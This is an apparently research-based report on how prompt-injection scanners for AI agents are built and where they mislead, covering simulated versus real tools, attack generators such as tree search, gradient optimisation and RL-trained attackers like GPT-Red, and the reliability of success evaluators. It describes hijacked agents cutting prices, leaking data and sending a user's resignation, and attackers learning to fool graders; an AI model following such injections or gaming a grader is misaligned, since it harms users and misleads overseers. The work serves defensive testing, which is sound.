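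It is hard to say how often model-simulated tools mislead testers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2 per cent for ToolEmu, an earlier test, without injections, of how agents handle vague instructions. A language model also did ToolEmu's scoring, so the simulated tools may not account for all of the errors.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It compared simulated and real tools on 320 paired tasks, and the models called tools in 84.7 per cent of cases whether the tools were simulated or real. But this small pilot used only OpenAI's models and studied agents that invent tool results, so it does not show that simulated tools give accurate results in injection tests. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulating models directly. They predict how a tool call changes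 an environment, and each prediction is compared with a program's output.

Scripted tools can be unrealistic too, especially when a call fails. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. A simulator based only on the documentation returned generic error messages. A simulator based on the real tools' behavior reproduced their specific error codes and formats much better. An agent may act differently after a generic error than after one that names the missing permission, which can affect whether an attack continues.

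Two laboratories can get different results from their own versions of the same scripted environment. The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of AgentDojo, and the documentation, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, compares it with the original. The same standard attack on the same release of GPT-4o succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time in the original and 31.4 per cent in the UK version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rates were close, at 7.3 and 8.5 per cent. The UK version runs the tool-use loop with different software. The original GPT-4o result also dates from June 2024, when the workspace suite was smaller, so the different mix of scenarios probably explains part of the gap.

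Scripted tools are better for comparing models or checking whether an update has made things worse, provided the version stays fixed. Model simulation is more useful for exploring an application whose tools nobody has scripted yet, but testers should confirm any findings with working tools.

### Tests with real software and real accounts

Some test environments fall between a simulation and a live system because they run real software in isolation. CAISI gave AgentDojo's agent a command line on a real Linux system inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the tester's machine, to see whether an attack could make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. *AgentCanary* (2026) uses a similar container along with controlled copies of outside services. This lets it record what happens when an action partly succeeds or the agent tries to recover from an error, which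 a prepared response would not show.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, used real accounts that they controlled. They installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, on a rented server and gave it a Gmail account, accounts on three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Across five models, between 10.7 and 29.6 per cent of the 169 attacks succeeded.

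Attacks through group chats succeeded every time, perhaps partly because of the agent's software around the model. Zhao and colleagues note that this software may pass an outsider's message to the model in a role that carries authority, as if it were an instruction from the user. A simulation that always labels outside text as a tool result would miss that flaw.

The rates are higher than in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but the models, attacks and rules all differed, so the comparison does not show that realism raises success rates. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* claims that it does, based on tests of similar risks, but its ranking of environments is doubtful in at least one place, since it lists AgentDojo among those that run real tools in containers. The competition's results suggest the opposite. Attacks succeeded in 4.8 per cent of attempts in the tool-use scenarios, 3.1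 per cent in the computer-use scenarios and 2.5 per cent in the coding scenarios, which the organisers had built from real transcripts and code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that models resist better in settings that resemble their safety training. But participants did not spread their efforts evenly, so the effect of realism is still unclear.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulated email-sending tool usually lacks the permission checks, logins and confirmation prompts that can stop a real one from sending, so a test can greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve.

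Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filtered incoming text and checked each tool call before it ran, then allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the defence stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded. It interrupted 1 per cent of 899 tool calls during harmless work. They had designed the defence around their own scenarios, so other attacks may get past it. The result also depends on the reviewer rejecting suspicious calls, and a busy employee may approve them out of habit.

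Simulations rarely include anyone watching for attacks. In its fullest configuration, Damianakis and Psounis's scanner can attack the same scenario up to 529 times. They point out that each failed attempt would give a real victim another chance to notice. The scanner's final success rate greatly overstates the risk to a company that blocks a sender after two suspicious emails.

Some omissions make agents look safer than they are. AgentDojo starts afresh after each task, while a real assistant may work for the same employee all week. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could have no effect until a later task gives the agent the tools to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues add that simulated tests may miss failures that depend on saved files, login procedures or where a message really came from.

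The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report average over hundreds of thousands of attempts by people of very different skill, a few of whom contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert who concentrated on one agent could do considerably better than the average, even with less information than the participants had. The rates are therefore not an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, although Dziemian and colleagues call them one because participants knew more than a real attacker would.

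## Where do the test attacks come from?

The attack generator fills the place marked for hostile text in a simulated mailbox. The simplest generators take prewritten attacks from a library. Others use a language model to search for text that works, train a model to write attacks, or use the target's weights to calculate which tokens to change.

The choice of test attacks depends first on the tester's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the output. Testers of a hosted model often see only the output, and without the weights they cannot use gradient-based optimisation. The other methods of producing attacks differ in how much they use the target's replies, what they cost and whether somebody else can repeat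 the test.

| Design | Access it needs | Feedback it uses | Main cost | Can somebody else repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | Sending inputs | None | One run per attack and scenario | Yes, with the same library |
| Search by an attacker model | Many queries | Replies, tool calls, a judge's scores | A new search for each target, and often for each scenario | Partly, because a new search finds different attacks |
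| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Many queries, mostly during training | Whether each attack succeeded, sometimes more | Training the attacker | Only if the developers release the attacker or its attacks |
| Gradient-based optimisation | The weights | How each token affects the output | Computing time on the tester's own hardware | Yes on an open model, no on a hosted one |

### Fixed libraries

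The attacks in a fixed library are static, and each one takes a single run per scenario. A developer can send the library before and after a model update and know that the attacks haven't changed.

But the attacks become outdated, because most entered a library after working on an earlier model, and providers have since had time to train against them. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, tried AgentDojo's six handwritten templates on hosted models. Over all 949 pairs, the best template succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20.5 per cent on GPT-4.1-nano and only 1.6 per cent on GPT-5-nano. Three different templates came first across the four models they tested, so a scanner that carried only one of them would have made some targets look safer than others because of the choice of template.

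The templates have mostly stopped working against recent models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.6-flash, with the standard static attack from AgentDyn, the newer test environment with longer tasks. That attack never succeeded, but an attacker model they had trained succeeded against all five within ten attempts, in 22 to 95 per cent of the scenarios depending on the target.

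Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed attacks or generic automated ones. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The adaptive results are close to worst-case figures, because Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and did not limit computing power much.

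If no attack in a fixed library succeeds, that is weak evidence that the target is safe. But anyone can copy a published attack, so a target that is still vulnerable to one needs fixing before the tester spends money on cleverer attacks.

### Search by an attacker model

In a search, one language model writes the attacks and improves them by watching the target. Hofer and colleagues adapted a well-known jailbreaking method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, to AgentDojo. It works roughly like this:

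1. The attacker model writes several candidate injections for a scenario.
2. The scanner places each one in the environment and runs the target.
3. A judge scores how far the target went along with the attacker's goal.
4. The scanner drops the weakest candidates, and the attacker model revises the others in light of the replies, the tool calls and the scores.

The loop ends when an attack seems to work or the budget runs out. The score matters because a record of only success or failure would not help the attacker model improve its attacks while all of them are failing.

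Seeing the target's replies helps an attacker. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that made the same number in sequence and saw its earlier results. The second attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew as both were allowed more attempts. The test used direct injections against a model from the GPT-5 series.

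### Search against gradients on 80 scenarios

Hofer and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of search with gradient-based optimisation. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four suites, making 80 pairs. Because both the optimisation and the target involve chance, they optimised each attack in four independent runs and tried every resulting injection six times, giving each pair 24 trials per method. GPT-5 wrote the attacks for the search. The judge that guided the search was often wrong, but the success rates come from AgentDojo's state checks.

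They also compared two kinds of attack. A single-task attack is written for one pair by an attacker who knows what the user will ask. A universal attack is a reusable wrapper meant to work with any goal and any user task. They optimised the universal attacks on 18 training pairs from three of the suites and held back the travel suite to test them in an unfamiliar setting.

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 | Average time per optimisation run |
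|---|---|---|---|
| Search, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| Search, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |
| Gradient, single-task | 23.0% | Under 1% | 1.5 hours |
| Gradient, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% | 21.9 hours |

Qwen3-4B is a small open model. The gradient figures for GPT-5 come from attacks that the researchers optimised on open models and sent to GPT-5 unchanged, because nobody outside OpenAI has its weights. A third target, the open model Gemma3-4B, was tested only with the gradient attacks, because no available software could serve it with the tool calls that the search needed.

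Search did about twice as well as the gradient method on Qwen3-4B, with less access to the model and in less time. I expect most testers to care more about the universal rows, because four universal searches take about ten hours and do just as well as 320 single-task searches, which take about 190 hours at 0.6 hours each.

 

On GPT-5, the average does not show how many pairs each kind of attack broke. Universal search attacks worked at least once in four attempts on 30 per cent of the pairs, and single-task attacks on only about 14 per cent, though the single-task attacks worked more reliably on the pairs they broke. In the travel suite, the universal attacks worked nearly as well as elsewhere on Qwen3-4B but never succeeded on GPT-5. A scanner that reuses such attacks in a new kind of application may therefore report that the application is safe when a new search would find attacks that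 work.

Success rates also varied by setting. On Qwen3-4B, single-task search succeeded in about 67 per cent of trials in the Slack suite. It did worst in the office workspace, where the universal gradient attack matched or beat it.

Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the model asked for more details before acting. Nobody in AgentDojo answers such questions, so the attack stops there. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked for clarification, which broke their test runs. They suggest that training models to ask before sensitive actions may be an effective defence. That defence would still depend on the user, who might approve the action.

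### How much depends on the attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated the search with the smaller GPT-5-mini writing the attacks and everything else unchanged. Using the original, stronger attacker instead of GPT-5-mini raised the success rate of single-task attacks from 36.6 to 44.6 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent on GPT-5. The rate for universal attacks rose more, from 10.7 to 45.2 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 0.4 to 4.7 per cent on GPT-5.

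A target that looks almost immune to universal attacks written by GPT-5-mini may look noticeably weaker when GPT-5 writes them using the same search method. The method's name alone is therefore a poor guide to how strong a scan's attacks were. Similarly, if a scanner's developers upgrade the attacker model between two scans, the success rate can rise even though the target has not changed.

An attacker model can also refuse to write attacks, because its provider has trained it not to help with them. In an early version of the search with GPT-5-mini, about 47 per cent of the final outputs were empty or contained a refusal. Changes to the set-up reduced this to about 23 per cent. Sometimes the attacker model wrote an injection that warned the target about the attack. The target passes these tests without having resisted anything, so a scanner that doesn't record the attacker's refusals will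 count them in the target's favour.

### Gradient-based optimisation

A gradient method starts with a string of tokens around the attacker's goal. It uses the model's weights to estimate how replacing each token would change the probability of the output the attacker wants. It tests a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Hofer and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that came from jailbreaking, where the desired output is usually the start of a compliant answer. Its attacks tend to look like gibberish with the goal in the middle.

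Chen and colleagues think the method is weak partly because of its origin, since a model can agree to a request without making the tool call correctly.

The gradients also may not help. Hofer and colleagues tested an otherwise identical version that proposed replacement tokens at random. It succeeded about 33 per cent of the time on the Slack and workspace suites, compared with about 25 per cent for the gradient method. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. They also report that the original version of the gradient method needs about a quarter of a million evaluations of the target to produce one short attack.

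Without a hosted model's weights, a tester could optimise an attack on an open model and try it on the hosted one. Hofer and colleagues tested this by running attacks optimised on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. They used 20 pairs and included only attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, which favoured transfer. The attacks succeeded 22 to 36 per cent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the universal attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time.

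All of those attacks came from one small source model, and optimising on several models at once might produce attacks that transfer better. Hofer and colleagues have some independent support from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. For now, gradient-based optimisation is a tool for developers who have the weights. A hosted model's resistance to attacks transferred from a small open model is very weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who can query it.

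### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A search starts from scratch with each new target. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model. The model writes attacks, receives a reward when one succeeds, and gradually becomes more likely to write attacks that earn rewards.

Early attempts had two problems. An attacker trained this way tends to repeat one successful attack with small variations. And for injections, no single grader could assign the rewards, because an action that is harmless after one request may be a hijacking after another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both by generating the goals separately from the attacks. A language model first produced a long, varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading. A second model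 then learned to write attacks for those goals. In some versions, the second model also earned a reward for making each attack different from its earlier ones.

The researchers believed this was the first automated method for testing indirect injections. They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 on hostile text in web pages, then tested them against GPT-4 Turbo with hostile text in the results of function calls. The attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time before training, and the trained versions averaged between 32 and 42 per cent. The version with the highest success rate had the least variety in style, and adding a reward for stylistic variety lowered the rate to 35 per cent.

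The goals were mild by today's standards, such as making the model include a link or answer in a certain style, so most successes showed up in the reply and required no tool call. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Beutel and colleagues also warned that an attacker rewarded by an automated grader may learn to fool the grader instead of the target, which remains a problem in the field.

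Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes tool-call injection attacks, with AgentDojo's own checks providing the main reward. The attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained it separately for each pair of user task and attacker goal. Because nearly all early attempts fail, a second model compares each new attack with the best one so far, which provides a training signal before any attack succeeds.

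| Target | Best fixed template | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking suite only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The trained attacker could test up to 260 attacks on each pair, so part of its lead comes from having more tries. A full scan of 949 pairs could take nearly 247,000 runs of the target. To measure what the training contributed, Chen and colleagues had the untrained attacker model generate attacks and kept the best. In the banking suite, this broke GPT-4.1-nano on 91 per cent of the pairs, compared with 98 per cent for the full method. On GPT-5-nano, the untrained model succeeded on 17 per cent and the full method on 37 per cent. Training seems to help mainly against targets that repeated guessing rarely breaks.

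It is less clear whether the method beats tree search. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues report 42.5 per cent for their method and 36.6 per cent for tree search. They took the tree search figure from an earlier version of Hofer's work, and it equals the rate that Hofer and colleagues later published for search with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. With GPT-5 as the attacker, search reached 44.6 per cent, so the ranking may depend more on the attacker model than on the method.

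### Training against current models

The most robust targets are also hard to train against, because an attacker that always fails never receives a reward and learns nothing. Yin and colleagues applied two existing training methods directly to GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, with query access only, and both ended with a success rate of zero. Their own training procedure produced an attacker that, in AgentDyn's 560 scenarios, succeeded on the first attempt 69.6 per cent of the time against Luna and 18.3 per cent against Terra. With ten attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 93.8 per cent of scenarios against Luna and 45.0 per cent against Terra.

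Those totals include AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios, which the attacker had trained on. It broke 31.7 per cent of the shopping scenarios, which it had not trained on, against Terra within ten attempts. It also broke 29.9 per cent of the scenarios in AgentDojo, none of which were in its training.

The same attacker also worked on six models that played no part in its training. On GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 47.3 per cent of scenarios within ten attempts. This need not conflict with the poor transfer that Hofer and colleagues found, because they moved finished attacks between models, while Yin and colleagues moved the attacker, which writes a new injection for every scenario. The attacker had also trained on much stronger models than Qwen3-4B.

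A trained attacker that is kept fixed can serve as a harder attack library for checking model updates. Yin and colleagues trained one against Muse-Spark-1.2, and it succeeded in 82.3 per cent of scenarios within ten attempts. The same attacker succeeded in 73.9 per cent against version 1.3, which Meta had announced was more resistant to injections. The standard static attack scored zero on both versions, so it could not have detected any improvement.

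### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained on a far larger scale. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models did. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run of its kind.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. It earned a reward when it made a defender model fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learned to resist one approach, GPT-Red had to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers kept using the same few tricks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attack that worked on one often failed on the others.

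GPT-Red worked under limits similar to those of a realistic indirect injection attack. It could typically change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it usually saw the user's latest message and the original text at the spot it could edit. Automated checks rejected attacks that broke these rules. But GPT-Red also had information that the sender of a poisoned email would rarely have, because it could query the defender before submitting an attack and sometimes saw the defender's full sequence of actions and token probabilities.

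To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human testers in 13 per cent. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues had written nine months earlier that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks.

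The announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues report average success rates, which would normally mean shares of attempts. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query. Query access therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would never produce.

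A second test targeted the AI agent running a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July. The test covered only one machine, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system even when the attacker doesn't know exactly how it is built.

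In a third test, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones.

### How GPT-5.6 did against GPT-Red

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure covers only direct injections, so a developer can't use it to predict how the model would handle the supplier's email. The test also uses the same attacker that helped train the model.

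Models fail much more often on harder selections of attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90 per cent of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model and just under 23 per cent on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks and whole types of task out of the training, and GPT-5.6 resisted these between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the time. In the rebuilt competition scenarios, which do test indirect injection, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. One class of direct injection, which other researchers discovered independently, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on Sol.

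The progress since GPT-5.1 looks real, because it appears in all of these comparisons. OpenAI says that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it does not refuse more legitimate requests. But GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several turns, so low failure rates against it are weaker evidence that the model resists those attacks. The Next Web reports that human testers still find things GPT-Red misses.

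### What outsiders cannot reproduce

OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skills do not reach real attackers. But outsiders therefore cannot repeat the 84 per cent result or the 0.05 per cent result, because they lack the attacker, its full training recipe and the company's private copy of the competition scenarios. They also can't run GPT-Red on Claude or Gemini to see whether GPT-5.6 is unusually robust or GPT-Red is weaker against models that have trained on its attacks.

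Even an outsider with a comparable attacker would have less information than OpenAI. OpenAI trained an earlier attacker to test the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas. This attacker could try each attack in a simulator and then read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this access as a deliberate advantage, since the company does not show those reasoning traces to outsiders. The attacker found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

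Outsiders can still test the same family of models with their own attackers, as Yin and colleagues did. Their success against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra shows that a provider's low failure rate against its own attacker cannot replace an independent scan of the model a developer intends to use. It does not contradict OpenAI's figure for Sol, because the models, scenarios and kinds of injection all differ.

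## How does a scanner decide that an attack succeeded?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that an evaluator judges successful, so it can't be more accurate than those judgments. The evaluator can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss an attack that worked (a false negative).

Besides text matching, state checks and judges, scanners can use tool-call comparison, which checks whether the model requested the forbidden function with the forbidden arguments. If the attack in the supplier's email example counts as successful only when a copy of the email reaches the outside address, all four kinds of evaluator could misjudge whether it succeeded.

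| Evaluator | What it examines | A false positive | A false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The reply | The assistant warns the employee about the planted request and quotes the outside address, which is the pattern the evaluator searches for | The assistant forwards the email and returns an ordinary summary |
| Tool-call comparison | The calls the model requested | The model requests the call, but the application blocks the unknown recipient | The assistant adds the outside address as a second recipient of a legitimate reply, and the rule examines only the first |
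| State check | The mailbox after the run | The sent folder already held an older message to the outside address before the test began | The assistant forwards the email, then deletes the copy from the sent folder, the only place the check looks |
| Judge | The reply, often with the tool calls and the attack | The assistant announces that it will forward the email, and the judge does not see that the call failed | The planted text convinces the judge that the employee's company had approved the forwarding |

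### Searching the reply for words

Text matching takes almost no compute and always produces the same result for the same reply, so it suits a scanner that sends thousands of prompts. But it can't distinguish a promise from a warning that contains the same words.

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues measured how often scanners' evaluators were wrong. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R and Mistral Small. (Giskard is a general scanner from the company Giskard, and CyberSecEval is Meta's scanner for models that write code.) They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts. All four scanners made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's error rate in recognising successful attacks was 37 per cent. PyRIT and Giskard, which used judges, were more reliable overall.

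One text matcher mistook the word "unethical" for a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to write unethical content. Another misclassified a reply because the model had left out a colon. One judge detected the harmful half of a two-part reply but wrongly passed the whole reply because the other half was a refusal.

These error rates belong to the versions of 2024 and say little about how accurate the same scanners are now.

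### One set of replies, two evaluators

Two members of the same team later took part in a larger study of garak, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), which kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the evaluator. The researchers ran 25 of garak 0.13.2's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, using up to 100 prompts per category in each run. Three runs per model produced about 23,000 replies. Garak's default evaluators, most of which match text or patterns, judged the replies. Grok 4.1 judged them separately, using a general description of what counts as a successful attack.

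The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on only 1.3 per cent in the category "continuation", but on 97 per cent in "misleading", which tests whether a model supports false claims. Random verdicts would differ about half the time, so a disagreement of 97 per cent suggests that the evaluators were testing for different things or that one of them had its verdicts reversed.

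To estimate which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing either set of verdicts. The default evaluators matched its labels 72 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Grok, 85 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4. A majority vote among the three judges matched them 88 per cent of the time.

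The default evaluators were still more accurate than Grok in four categories, so accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent when Grok replaced 17 evaluators. Replacing all of them gave 89.3 per cent and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only the few worst raised accuracy to about 82 per cent and added 15 cents.

Erez and colleagues also report that a scanner's ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, so a reported rate of 40 per cent could mean anything from 7 to 73 per cent. They calculated this range by adding and subtracting the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The score would move by the full 33 points only if every disagreement went the same way, and it would not move at all if the disagreements split evenly. However, 33 points may not be the maximum. In the category on controversial topics, Grok matched GPT-5.2 on only 59.5 per cent of replies,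 which gives a range of about 40 points each way by the same method.

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. Judges may share its mistakes, which would inflate their scores relative to text matching. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four real ones, so it overstated the number of successes by six, or three percentage points. An error of that size could easily explain the differences among the judges, but it can't explain the 17-point gap between Grok and the defaults.

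The study is only indirect evidence about tool-call injection because its categories mostly concern what a model writes, such as malware or false claims. The closest category is latent injection, where the hostile instruction is in a document the model has to process. In that category, the default evaluators and Grok were almost equally accurate, at 89.3 and 91.3 per cent. Neither had to detect whether a model had called a function with the attacker's arguments.

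### Comparing the call and its arguments

A tool call is structured, so an ordinary program can compare it with the call the attacker wanted without anyone interpreting prose. The comparison must include the arguments. If an employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to a colleague, and an attack hidden in that email also tries to send a message, a scanner that checks only the tool's name will count the legitimate message as a successful attack.

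Scoring attacks by tool name, without checking the arguments, can account for nearly all of a reported success rate. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an existing injection test that scored attacks this way, then applied the same rule to 258 recorded attack runs of GPT-5.6-Terra and Llama 3.1 8B, some with defences switched on. Scored by name, 21.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Checking the arguments as well reduced the rate for the same runs to 1.2 per cent. Scoring by name had misclassified 53 runs. Many of the user tasks required a database query, and the database tool was also on the attacker's list, so an agent that ignored the injection and queried the database for the user was recorded as compromised.

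A test can also inflate the success rate by selecting the attacker's tools for the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises the test suite Agent Security Bench for adding these tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them. The suite counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of them. When GPT-4o could choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the success rate fell from more than 70 per cent to 9.25 per cent.

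In some attacks, the tool call's arguments are the only sign that anything went wrong. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false claim meant to raise it to $1,074.99. The agent has to call the refund tool whether or not the attack works, so only the amount shows whether the buyer influenced the decision.

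Strict comparison can hide cases where a model followed an injection but made a mistake in carrying it out. If the assistant tries to forward the supplier's email but mistypes the outside address, the attacker gets nothing and the attack counts as a failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore uses two measures on AgentDojo. The strict measure requires that the attacker's goal be achieved with the right arguments, and the relaxed measure also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete ones. The strict measure is better for estimating harm from that particular attack, but the relaxed one is better for finding out whether the model follows hostile instructions, which matters because a slightly more capable model might get the address right.

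### Inspecting the environment afterwards

A state check comes closest to measuring harm, because it looks for the attack's effect. But somebody has to write a check for every goal, and each check can only find changes that its writer thought of. For example, a check on the sent folder will miss an assistant that leaks the supplier's email through a link to a cloud folder instead of forwarding it.

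The state before the run matters too. Debenedetti and colleagues give the programs that check AgentDojo's user tasks copies of the environment from before and after the run. In the email case, comparing the two copies would prevent the false positive caused by an older message in the sent folder.

A state check can be too strict as well as too narrow. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the check on AgentDojo's task of summarising Bob's article for Alice passes only if Alice's inbox contains exactly one more message than before. An agent that sends the right summary but also follows an injected request to send a link therefore fails the user's task. The paper also notes that some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so that no agent could complete the task. Fixing both kinds of problem raised the share of user tasks that the same GPT-4o model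 completed under attack from about 61 to 72 per cent.

Those errors concern the user's task, but a check on the attacker's goal can fail for the same reason. If the check requires exactly one forwarded message, the scanner will record the attack as failed when the assistant forwards the supplier's email twice.

### Did the attack reach the model?

None of the four evaluators can tell an ignored instruction from an attack that never reached the model.

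In the test that Shaw audited, the software inserted an attack only if the scenario described its location with one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks were never delivered, but the test still ran and counted those scenarios. This and scoring by tool name produced a success rate of 62.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected test, the model opened the material containing the injection in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed the injection. The corrected test used different attacks, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the evaluator. Shaw also warns that the attacks were static and that a score of zero against them does not mean the model is safe.

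Before using a scenario, Zhang and colleagues tested whether its attack would reach the agent. They replaced the attack with a harmless marker and confirmed that the marker appeared in one of the agent's tool results. During a real scan, a scanner can check this by searching the log for the attack text. If the target never received the text, the scanner should put the attempt in a separate category rather than count it as resistance.

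A crash in the scoring code can also make a model look resistant to an attack. Zhang and colleagues count a check that produces an error as false, so if the program that looks for the attacker's refund crashes, the attack counts as a failure. A scanner needs a way to mark such attempts as invalid.

### A judge tested against state checks

Because AgentDojo has a state check for every goal, Hofer and colleagues could measure how often a judge was right about tool-call injection. In their tree search, GPT-5-mini scored each attack from 1 to 10 based on the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tool calls the attacker wanted and the agent's first response.

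The judge scored how strongly that first response showed an intention to follow the attack. That score helps guide a search, but an agent that begins to comply may later get an argument wrong, stop to ask a question or complete only one of two required actions. The state check is based on what has happened by the end.

Recall and precision describe the judge's errors. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real successes.

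| Target | Recall | Precision | Share of all verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 29.4% | 85.9% |

The judge missed nothing, but about half of its flags on Qwen3-4B and seven in ten on GPT-5 were false alarms.

The last column overstates how well the judge did on GPT-5. These figures imply that about 6 per cent of the attacks on GPT-5 really succeeded, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time while missing every successful attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when successes are rare.

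Precision is also hard to compare between targets. By the same arithmetic, the judge wrongly flagged as successful about 15 per cent of the failed attacks on GPT-5 and about 97 per cent of those on Qwen3-4B. Yet its precision was lower on GPT-5, where few of the flagged attacks had really succeeded. Using one judge for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, since its errors can depend heavily on the model it is judging.

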